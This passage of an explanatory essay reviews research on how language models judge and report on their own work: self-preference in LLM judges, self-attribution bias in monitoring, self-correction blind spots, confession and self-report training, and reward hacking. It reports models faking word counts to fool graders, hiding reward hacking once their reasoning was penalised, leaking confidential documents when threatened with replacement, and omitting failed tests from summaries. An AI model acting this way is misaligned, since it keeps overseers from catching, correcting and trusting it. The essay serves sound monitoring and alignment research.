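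The easiest remedy is to remove the author's name. This should help where a label causes the bias, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels can shift a verdict in either direction. But *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that self-preference persists when judges do not know who wrote what. A judge can still recognise the author from the style of the text, or simply prefer that style.

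Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style. With answers in an "attractive" style, the DBG score of the basic version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. The remaining bias could come from the content, or from the random guessing that Roytburg and colleagues found in small judges. Rewriting is of limited use for safety checks because it can disguise who wrote a program, but won't remove a bug if it preserves what the program does.

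Another approach, tested by Yang and colleagues, is to have judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then go with the majority of those choices. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average across four strongly biased models. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, while the other three models' bias fell by less than 20% on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first was less reliable and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

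### Gold labels and internal steering

Developers can use gold labels to detect a judge's bias and partly correct for it. If the judge's DBG score is 10 points on a representative sample, a developer can subtract 10 points from the win rate the judge reports for itself on similar work. This corrects the average but not the individual verdicts. In the example of ten pairs, the judge's 80% would fall to the correct 70%, but the developer still wouldn't know which two bad answers the judge had approved. The corrected rate is therefore good enough for a leaderboard but no use for deciding whether to merge a particular patch.

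Developers can also train the judge on the labels, or try to remove the bias from inside the model. Barzdukas and colleagues compared these options using Llama-3.1-8B, which judged its own summaries of news articles against those of GPT-3.5. Three other models supplied the gold labels. A written reminder about self-preference corrected none of the harmful choices, while fine-tuning corrected 49%.

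For the internal approach, called steering, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity across biased choices and across fair ones. They added the difference between the two averages, called a steering vector, to the model's activity while it judged. They also searched for a vector by repeatedly adjusting it to make the fair choice more likely. Three of the four vectors they tested reversed 97% of the harmful choices.

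The vectors also reversed many correct choices. The last column below applies the measured rates to the ten pairs from the start of this section, of which the judge originally got seven right. It assumes that the one good answer the judge wrongly rejected stays rejected.

| Method | Harmful self-preferences reversed | Justified self-preferences reversed | Correct choices of the rival reversed | Correct choices out of ten |
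|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% | 7.2 |
| Steering, vector found by search | 97% | 47% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Steering, vector from averages | 97% | 87% | 23% | 3.5 |

Both vectors in the table come from examples with the authors hidden. Either one makes the judge less biased but also worse at judging. The vector from averages corrects nearly every harmful choice, but mostly by teaching the judge to vote against itself regardless of quality. Fine-tuning removes only half of the harm but leaves the judge slightly more accurate. A different mix of pairs would change these totals, and steering might do better on a larger model, but counting only the biased choices a remedy reverses would still leave out its effect on the judge's other choices.

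Pombal and colleagues found that the majority vote of a panel from five model families reduced GPT-5's ratio on the programming task from 20.2 to 4.2. This improvement depends on the panel members making different mistakes. Code can also be checked without a judge by running tests, which could detect all 128 failures that GPT-5 approved.

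## Do models judge an action more gently after taking it?

A model that picks its own answer over another model's may do so because it prefers its own writing style. Khullar and colleagues ruled out this explanation by having models judge the same action more than once, changing only where it appeared in the conversation. They found that models tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own, an effect they call self-attribution bias.

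### The same patch in three places

A conversation with a language model consists of turns, and hidden labels mark each one as the user's or the model's. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- In a fresh context, the patch appears in a user's message in a new conversation, as a proposal with no stated author.
- In the previous-turn arrangement, the patch is in the model's own last turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
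- In the same-turn arrangement, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To measure judgments of correctness, they had models fix real bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, then rate the patches. Each project's own tests showed which patches worked. To measure judgments of risk, they hid comments in the code that looked like notes from a maintainer and asked for something insecure, such as an unsafe shell command. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, so a good reviewer should have rejected them all. Other experiments covered computer use, such as responding to scam emails. In one, a model threatened with replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

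Models' ratings of their own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. With 100 working patches and 100 broken ones, there are 10,000 ways to pair a working patch with a broken one. Ratings made in a fresh context would put about 100 of those pairs in the wrong order, and ratings made in the same turn about 1,100.

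The model raised its ratings of broken patches more than its ratings of working ones, so the two groups overlapped more. If it had raised every rating by the same amount, the AUROC would not have changed, and a stricter threshold would have fixed the problem.

In one setting, the bias made a judge five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted comments, though how serious that increase is depends on the starting approval rate. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were one-fifth to one-tenth as common.

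Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference to its risk ratings. In a fresh context, a model's average ratings for the same insecure patches typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named that model, another model or nobody as the author. Seven of the ten models were harsher on average toward essays they had not written when the conversation presented the essays as theirs.

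Seeing its earlier answer can also make a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose a city's latitude from two options, then let it answer again, usually after advice from a supposed second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible.

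Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. Their experiments used short conversations and older models than developers use now, so the bias could be much larger or smaller in a current agent after hours of work.

### Why fixed examples flatter a self-monitor

A developer might test whether a model can monitor itself by asking it to rate transcripts with known faults, which usually came from another model or a person. Khullar and colleagues found that such a test can entirely miss a model's leniency toward its own actions. When they inserted another model's patches into the judge's own turns, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn arrangements.

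The paper's text attributes these figures to Claude Sonnet 4, but its chart shows GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude rating GPT-5's, so the comparison may involve two different judges. A broader test still supports the conclusion. When the models rated one another's patches as well as their own, the bias appeared mostly when a model rated its own.

A threshold chosen on fixed examples can miss faults if a model rates its own work more gently. Suppose a model gives five faulty patches by another model scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 for correctness, and the developer decides to block anything below 6, which catches all five. If the model rates its own equally faulty patches two points higher, they score 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and two of them get through. The miss rate is then 40%, although the developer expected zero.

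A reliable test therefore has to be on-policy, meaning the model judges what it has just produced. This takes more work, because the developer must let the model make its own mistakes and then find them by other means, such as running tests. Anthropic's favouritism test for Claude Mythos Preview used a weaker model's transcripts, so it could not have revealed a bias towards judging an action more gently after taking it.

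The weaker format is also cheaper. A follow-up question saves computation by reusing stored results, as Anthropic's self-assessment of conversations does. Khullar and colleagues warn that this saving probably comes with worse monitoring.

### Errors that a model corrects only for other people

Khullar and colleagues asked models for a rating, while Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model would correct an error without being asked. Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In the simplest case, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted answer was 3. One model corrected the error in the user's message, but when the error was in its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting it.

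The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in users' messages and 20% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. Dividing by the first figure allows for errors that the model could not have corrected anyway.

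Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. These are results for several models on arithmetic word problems:

| Model | Accuracy, error in user's message | Accuracy, error in model's reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 1.9% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 19.0% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88.4% | 32.8% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 65.5% | 33% |
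| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (trained to reason) | 88.9% | 91.6% | −3% |

On trivial questions such as 1 + 1, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of users' errors but only 42.7% of the errors in its own replies, a larger gap than on the word problems. A more likely reason than difficulty is that a short answer already looks finished. A model has to respond to a user's message, but it can end its own reply at any point, and nobody has asked it to check. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who supposedly made the error from the effect of where the error appears in the conversation.

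The planted errors also make the blind spot look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Tsui collected real errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, so they evidently had the knowledge to catch at least that share. But they still left about nine in ten uncorrected, even when the errors no longer appeared to be their own.

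### Moving a false step out of the model's reasoning

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning, then told the model to audit that reasoning and name anything wrong. In other versions, they added an exact copy of the false step as a user's message, a calculator's output, or an entry in the system's memory. They used the same request in every version.

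The experiments covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and subject. In ten of the 12, at least one of the relabelled versions significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the false step, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the false arithmetic when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but flagged it 87% of the time when a copy appeared as a memory. Repetition alone does not explain the increase. For Qwen2.5-72B, a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate only from 17% to 23%, while a copy labelled as a memory raised it to 70%.

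Each combination had only 30 problems, and the researchers kept only those where the model had failed to correct the planted error. After they adjusted for the number of comparisons, nine of the 12 combinations still showed a significant gain.

More importantly, relabelling did not improve the final answers. Without it, the two largest open models solved 70% to 77% of the arithmetic problems, because they often recalculated correctly without mentioning the false step. None of the relabelled versions changed this significantly. Llama's accuracy fell from 70% to 57% in the memory version, but chance could explain the drop. Relabelling may still help an overseer who needs a list of errors.

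Chen and colleagues also reversed the test to see whether models would adopt a false claim. On problems it could normally solve, Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. A one-sentence instruction to treat its memory as true raised the rate for outside claims to 70%.

### Self-correction before and after reasoning models

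*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) traces doubts about self-correction to a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues argued that unfair comparisons had made self-correction look better than it was. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), the survey identified finding errors, rather than fixing them, as the weak step.

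At least in older models, the ability to recognise a mistake can differ from the ability to fix it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave models their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of them as wrong but fixed 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and fixed 29%, apparently because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even if the model never noticed a mistake.

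Many later models have been trained in reasoning. They write out long working before they answer and often pause to check it. This seems to have nearly removed Tsui's blind spot, as the last row of the table suggests, but it is less clear that the checking catches many natural mistakes. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models did on mathematics problems after first reaching an answer. More than 90% of the later reflections confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This checking made up 17% to 48% of the text the models produced and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *FoE* (2026) likewise reports that reflection removed very few of the errors in such models' reasoning.

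These findings are compatible, because Tsui planted errors that the models could often correct, while Kang and colleagues studied errors that remained after careful work. Their measure also leaves out mistakes a model fixed before its first answer. Training on examples with more reflection improved accuracy, almost entirely by making the first answer better.

Stav and colleagues found that a separate second look helps most when the answer is easy to check. On logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying every condition, revision removed about two-thirds of errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%, and it changed no correct answers to wrong ones. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. The value of review also depends on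 how much checking a model has already done. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* found that Claude and Codex had opposite outcomes when they reviewed their own drafts, and suggests that the two do different amounts of checking while they write.

### Habit, labels or recognition?

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, the median example contains no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections of reasoning written by models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot of the 14 models by 89% without further training.

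A learned habit explains well why a model fails to interrupt itself, but it explains Khullar and colleagues' results less well. Their models were explicitly asked to judge the work, and the bias persisted in models trained to reason.

Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to the labels that mark who is speaking. They think training teaches models to respond to outside claims, but not to treat their own reasoning as something they can reject. Tsui found a possible internal basis for this by comparing a model's activity when an error was in the user's message with its activity when the error was in its own reply. Subtracting the difference raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on word problems with an error in its own reply from 2% to 26%, still well below the 65% it reached when the error was in the user's message.

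An answer placed in a model's previous turn can affect its later answers even if the model didn't write it. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted "Yes" or "No" as a model's previous reply to a question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed its answer to a different question on the same topic. The effect appeared to depend on a single pattern of internal activity in each of 22 open models, and suppressing that pattern removed at least 83% of the effect. However, the experiment used survey questions and did not ask the models to review anything.

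Labeling the speaker is not enough by itself, however. When Chen and colleagues put the false step in a system message with a nonsense tag, Qwen2.5-72B flagged it 30% of the time, about as often as when they only put brackets around it (33%). With the tag "memory", the model flagged it 70% of the time. The tag's meaning seems to have mattered at least as much as the message's formal role.

Khullar and colleagues' coding results suggest that recognition also plays a part. Models judged patches accurately when their own work appeared in a user's message or another model's work appeared in their own turn. Their judgment got worse only when their own work appeared in their own turn. Recognition need not involve self-awareness, since it might be enough that the text is highly predictable to the model and appears where its own text normally goes. But recognition is not always necessary for leniency,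 because in some computer-use tests models were also lenient about actions they had not produced.

These experiments probably measure related but different failures. Habit probably explains most of the cases where models don't correct themselves spontaneously, while the lenient ratings seem to require both familiar text and its place in the conversation. A model could show both failures without trying to protect itself. Khullar and colleagues point out that a model with no hidden plan can still approve its own bad actions, so such approval is not good evidence of deliberate deception.

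### What a fresh context can repair

All three explanations suggest the same easy remedy, which is to copy the work into a new conversation and ask for the judgment there. Wang's team at Anthropic does this with its second reviewing agent. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a similar system at the company GA technologies, where each reviewing agent starts without the history of the conversation that launched it.

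The evidence that using a fresh session improves a full review is weaker than the evidence that it improves ratings. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model look for them. It found 27% of the errors in a fresh session and 28% in the session that had produced the work. The fresh-session review had fewer false alarms and so a slightly higher combined score (28.6% against 27.1%), but chance could explain the difference. It clearly beat a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%.

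Song first reported that reviewing in a fresh session had a clear advantage over a single review in the original session. That clear advantage disappeared after Song excluded a batch of results whose findings had mostly appeared word for word in the script that saved them. The small difference that remains does not contradict Khullar and colleagues, because self-attribution bias in code is strongest when a model judges its own mistakes, and Song had planted the errors in this test.

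A fresh context also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. The new conversation uses the same model weights, so whatever led the model to write an unsafe function may also lead it to approve the function later. This may be why GPT-5 marked so many of its own failures as passes in Pombal and colleagues' programming test. How often copies of a model share errors is a separate question from how the presentation of the work affects the model's judgment.

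Starting afresh can also remove useful information. A reviewer who sees only a command to delete a branch cannot tell whether the user asked for it. The sensible compromise is to give the reviewer the user's instructions, the relevant files and the test results, but not the model's own explanation of why its work is fine. Anthropic's auto mode does nearly this, although it also leaves out tool results.

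A developer can measure how much a fresh context helps by having the model judge the same 100 faults of its own twice, once in the turn that produced them and once in a fresh context. Suppose it misses 40 in the original turn and 15 in the fresh context. Moving the review then catches 25 more faults but takes some extra computation. To catch the other 15, the developer needs something the model doesn't already have, such as a test result or a judge that makes different mistakes.

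## Can training give a model a reason to own up?

A fresh context can make a model a better judge of its own work, but it doesn't change what training rewarded. If a coding agent's training score depends on whether its work looks finished, an agent that admits it skipped the tests will score lower than one that doesn't mention it. Kaplow and Shavell's remedy for firms with the same reason to stay silent was to reduce the penalty for confessing, and AI developers have started to try something similar.

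### A second answer, scored only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces two outputs. The first is its ordinary answer, which is scored during training for correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. The second is a confession, which is scored only for honesty. The confession does not affect the answer's score, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated.

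The model writes its confession when a system message asks for one after the answer. The confession has three parts:

- a list of every instruction, constraint and objective the answer should have met, including unstated ones;
- an assessment of whether the answer met each of them;
- a list of uncertainties and difficult judgment calls.

A separate reward model, which scores outputs during training, then checks whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are covered.

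In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. This was hard for the model, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, apparently to persuade a grader that the counts were right. In its confession, it marked the word counts as a failure and wrote that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over these tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The miss rate, which is the share of violations the model failed to confess, is higher. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. The tests probably provoked misbehaviour often, which would put the true miss rate closer to 9% than to 44%.

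According to OpenAI, almost all the misses occurred because the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't noticed its mistake. Confession training therefore seems to make a model more willing to admit faults but do much less to help it recognize them. It is hard to be sure, because a model that hides a fault it knows about could look just as confused. The model also confesses in the same conversation in which it wrote the answer, and Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own work too gently in that setting. It might notice some of the faults it missed if it reviewed the answer in a fresh context.

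### The model keeps what it gained

OpenAI rewarded honest admissions, so r, the penalty for confessing in the self-reporting inequality, was zero or negative. For firms, this would be full amnesty, which encourages violations.

Confession training avoids part of that problem because confessing doesn't weaken deterrence. A firm under full amnesty escapes its fine by confessing, but the grader of the OpenAI model's main answer still marks down any violation it catches, whatever the confession contains.

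Rewarding confessions doesn't add any deterrence either. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare confessions to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep what it earned by misbehaving. If the letter with the false word counts fooled its grader, the letter kept its high score even after the model confessed.

Training can make a model's confessions more accurate while its answers get worse. In one OpenAI experiment, a less capable model graded both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit this grader, so its answers scored higher and higher while a stronger evaluator found that they were getting worse. Yet its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly 100% of its failures to comply. A developer who checked only the accuracy of the confessions would have missed the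 decline in the answers.

Confessions are useful only if somebody acts on them, for instance by discarding the answer or repairing the grader that the model fooled. But lowering the reward for any answer that the model confesses was bad would raise r, and the model could then score better by not confessing. A developer can use confessions in other ways, such as by writing better tests for the kind of cheating they reveal. The model would then lose points because a test caught it, whether or not it confessed.

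### Is the truth easier to tell?

OpenAI usually has no independent record of whether the model complied. If it had one, it could penalise violations directly and wouldn't need a confession. It therefore relies on the assumption that the model can produce a true account, backed by evidence, more easily than a false one that convinces the grader.

We can state the assumption more exactly. Suppose the model has broken a rule. Let t be the chance that the grader accepts an honest admission, and u the chance that it accepts a false denial. If the reward is the same whenever the grader accepts the confession, honesty pays when

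t > u

This holds even if the grader is weak. If it catches only 10% of false denials, u is 90%, and honesty still earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts more than 90% of honest admissions. With r at zero, the model faces no penalty for confessing, so it needs only a small chance of being caught before it will confess, while a firm that does face a penalty needs a substantial one.

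Training can backfire if the original answer has already misled the grader. If the grader wrongly concludes that every sentence in the letter has the right number of words, it will reject the honest admission and accept the denial, and training will teach the model to lie. In OpenAI's experiment this evidently didn't happen often enough to matter. One likely reason is that an admission identifies what the grader needs to check. A weak model may not count the words in a long letter unprompted, but it can check the first sentence once the admission has identified it.

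The assumption is weakest for violations that leave no trace, because the model can simply deny them without inventing an elaborate story. If an agent chose a worse solution for a reason it never wrote down, the grader has nothing to check the denial against, and t may be no higher than u. Training then gives the model no direct reason to be honest, so its honesty depends on whether it carries over a habit it learned on faults the grader could check. A more capable model may also become better at inventing evidence. OpenAI calls its work a proof of concept that used little computation and training data, and doesn't yet know whether the honesty would persist with training at larger scale.

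### Practising on small mistakes

A method called self-report fine-tuning directly tests whether honesty carries over. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate 770 short examples. In each, the model answered a school-level question, correctly in half of the examples and falsely in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of the examples mentioned secrets or hidden aims.

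The researchers then gave the model much longer tasks, of 20 to 150 turns, each with an extra instruction that it had to follow and keep secret. While organising a day trip, for example, it had to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. While booking travel, it had to choose only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. Afterwards the researchers asked it to choose between two statements, one of which was an admission that it had hidden goals.

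The original GPT-4.1 always denied having any. After the training, the model's answers separated the cases with a secret instruction from those without one almost perfectly, with an average F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines precision, the share of admissions that are true, with recall, the share of real secrets the model admits:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model made false admissions at most 1% of the time, so a score of 0.98 implies that it concealed roughly 3% to 4% of the secrets. It disclosed their content less reliably, revealing between 28% and 100% of the details under further questioning, depending on the task. The original model revealed none. When the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it slipped up, it still revealed about as much in three of the four tasks.

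Two follow-up experiments help explain why such simple training carried over so widely. In the first, the researchers supplied the false answers and trained the model only on the admissions. The effect largely disappeared, with the model detecting far fewer of its secrets on two tasks and revealing no details on any. Training a model to admit a mistake seems to teach it honesty mainly when it has learned to make that mistake itself, much as a test of self-monitoring has to use the model's own work.

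The second used hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, and so presumably believed it. Models trained to call that answer true, in line with the original model's belief, became much more honest about secret instructions, while those trained to call it false, which was correct, hardly did. Self-report fine-tuning therefore appears to train a model to report what it believes. An overseer wants this from a model that is hiding something, but it won't reveal a fault the model doesn't know about.

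The method also has limits that its main score doesn't reflect. The trained model carried out its secret instructions as often as before, so the training, like confessions, improved reporting but not conduct. The model admitted what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. It could also read the secret in its instructions, whereas an aim picked up during training might be harder for a model to describe.

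Confessing also meant disobeying an order to keep quiet, so the model may have confessed partly because it had become worse at following orders. In a separate test, it followed system instructions over conflicting user requests 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think the decline contributed to the confessions but wasn't the main cause.

In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to flag their own misconduct as it happened, which greatly reduced the amount that went undetected.

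### A reviewer that stays switched off

Confession training and self-report fine-tuning both change the weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, so they could have side effects on that work. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the honesty into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on and off. The adapter stays off until the model has answered. The developer then switches the adapter on and asks for a review that ends in a pass or a fail. This lets the developer make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without making the model more cautious in its ordinary work.

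To make the training examples, the researchers gave a model the same task under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a particular fault. For instance, an instruction to avoid upsetting an essay's author encourages flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews with access to both versions, so it had information about what pushed the model towards the fault that someone reading only the answer would lack.

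The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit its graders' odd preferences and never to admit doing so. The preferences, such as one for answers that give a country's population in brackets, were fictional, so an outsider couldn't know about them.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers it flagged | Clean answers it passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, adapter off | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
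| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter on, rereading the whole conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter on, using the model's original internal states | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

Dietz and colleagues compare their 96% with a baseline near 0%, which exaggerates the gain because the two figures measure different things. The 0% is the share of exploiting answers that the untrained model admitted to. The 96% is an average that also includes clean answers, and a reviewer that passes everything would score 50% on it. A more useful comparison is with the ordinary Llama, which had no hidden knowledge to draw on and had a miss rate of about 54%, against 3.4% for the adapter.

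The adapter clearly used information the outsider lacked. Some of its reviews named the fictional preferences, and it could list several of them even in an empty conversation. But this doesn't show that it could observe what the model was computing when it wrote a particular answer. The version that worked directly from the model's original internal states did worse than the one that reread the conversation from the start. The secret was stored in the model's weights, and the adapter may have worked mostly by getting the model to use it. Each version was trained only once, so the difference between them could be partly luck.

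The honesty carried over well to most new kinds of fault. An adapter trained without examples of exploiting graders or related faults also averaged 96.0%. On a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, accuracy was 93.9% on the kinds of fault in the training data and 90.6% on others. The exception was made-up statistics, which the adapters detected very poorly unless they had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model that flatters a user in some sense knows it is doing so, whereas a model that invents a number may never represent the number as false, and so would have nothing to admit.

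They also tried to manipulate the reviewer, which bears on O'Shei's worry that the words that persuade a model to misbehave will also persuade it to approve the result. None of 30 attempts to make the main model produce harmful content fooled the reviewer, though this shows only that the true rate is probably below about 10%. When the attacker targeted the reviewer directly, it succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding a short line about manipulation to the reviewer's instructions stopped 50 further attempts on a Qwen model but made no difference on a Gemma model. Separating the reviewer from the main model seems to protect the reviewer much better against accidental persuasion than against an attacker who knows it is there.

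### When the admission costs something

The reasoning a model writes before answering often mentions shortcuts the model is about to take, which makes it an unplanned self-report. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use an accident at Google to explain why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident happened in a small training run, separate from any released model, where a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task) also applied to the written reasoning.

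Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the training run, terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

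If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the original 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the 126. An overseer who monitored the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter and become harder to see.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, which can increase during training anyway as a model discovers loopholes.

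In both Google's accident and OpenAI's weak-grader experiment, a model learned to exploit its grader. OpenAI's model could admit this without penalty and did so increasingly often, while Google's lost points for mentioning it and mentioned it less over time. The models and tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but both results fit the inequality's prediction that confessions depend on the penalty for confessing, even when the ability to detect the violation stays much the same.

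### When a model marks its own work

A developer can also skip the separate grader and use the model's judgment of its own answers as the training reward. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early example. A Llama 2 model wrote several answers to each request, scored them and trained on the resulting preferences. Over three rounds, it got better at both following instructions and judging answers.

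Pan, He and colleagues found this danger in the same year, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. A language model revised essays in response to scores and comments from the same model acting as judge. The judge's scores diverged from people's ratings and overstated how much the essays had improved. The model's weights never changed, which shows that repeated revision can exploit a judge without any training. The severity of the problem depended partly on whether the writer and the judge shared the same conversation history.

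Both results make sense if the judge catches some of the model's failures and misses others. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 tasks right. Judging its own work, it passes all 70, catches 18 of the 30 failures and passes the other 12:

| | Before training on its own verdicts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks really done right | 70% | 85% |
| Tasks the model judges right | 82% | 100% |
| Miss rate on its own failures | 40% | 100% |

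The second column assumes that training removes every kind of answer the model rejected and leaves the rest in the same proportions, so that 70 of every 82 are right. This improves the model a good deal, but the only failures left are ones it can't detect, so its self-assessment, which used to catch most failures, is now worthless as a check. More rounds of the same training won't improve the model further, and will make it worse if it also scores some attractive failures above plain successes.

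German banks' risk estimates became unreliable in a similar way once capital requirements depended on them. The more a developer uses a model's self-judgment to improve the model, the less it should trust that judgment for monitoring. Confession training keeps these uses apart, because a separate model scores the confession and that score isn't used to train the answer. Similarly, when Anthropic trained Claude to assess conversations, it rewarded Claude for agreeing with a different model's verdicts.

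Recent models also reason about graders without prompting. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic describes an early training version that had to add a post to a business's scheduling tool. Nobody had mentioned a grader, but the model listed what one would probably check. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a version without the usual safeguards had to balance two goals and favoured one, reasoning that the grader probably couldn't verify the other. Anthropic saw no clear cases of the finished model speculating openly about graders on ordinary tasks, and the model's misleading claims of success had become rarer. Still, the company considers the trend concerning because it implies a model that cares more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding. In its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that awareness of graders increased during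 training.

A model that marks its own work wouldn't have to guess what the grader wanted.

### Does Claude report its own failed tests?

Developers probably rely on the summary a coding agent writes when it finishes more than on any other self-report. Anthropic evaluates these summaries by giving a model the record of a coding session that went partly wrong. For example, some tests fail, a feature the user asked for is missing, or the agent made a design decision without approval. A user then asks for a summary, sometimes adding a leading remark about what a great job the model did, but doesn't ask whether anything went wrong. The model fails if it doesn't mention the important problems.

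Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 failed 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the later card, gives 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. If these figures are right, the newer models report bad news unprompted far more reliably than Claude models did a short time earlier. These are true miss rates, unlike OpenAI's 4.4%, because every session in the test contained something to report. They don't measure how often a model reports problems that aren't there.

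A related test separates noticing a problem from reporting it. Claude has to analyse data in which a few measurements are broken, using code that handles them badly, for example by counting a missing value as zero. The most common failure among earlier models was to notice that the code was questionable and report the resulting number anyway. Opus 4.5 did this especially often, and more skill at finding bugs wouldn't have prevented this failure. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model never to report a false number on this test.

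One weakness of the summary test is that Claude didn't do the work in the sessions it summarised. Anthropic inserted them into the conversation as if it had. Khullar and colleagues' work makes this weakness more serious, because models are often stricter about work inserted this way than about their own, so the real rate could be well above 3.7%. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that the sessions were shorter than many in which the problem occurs in practice.

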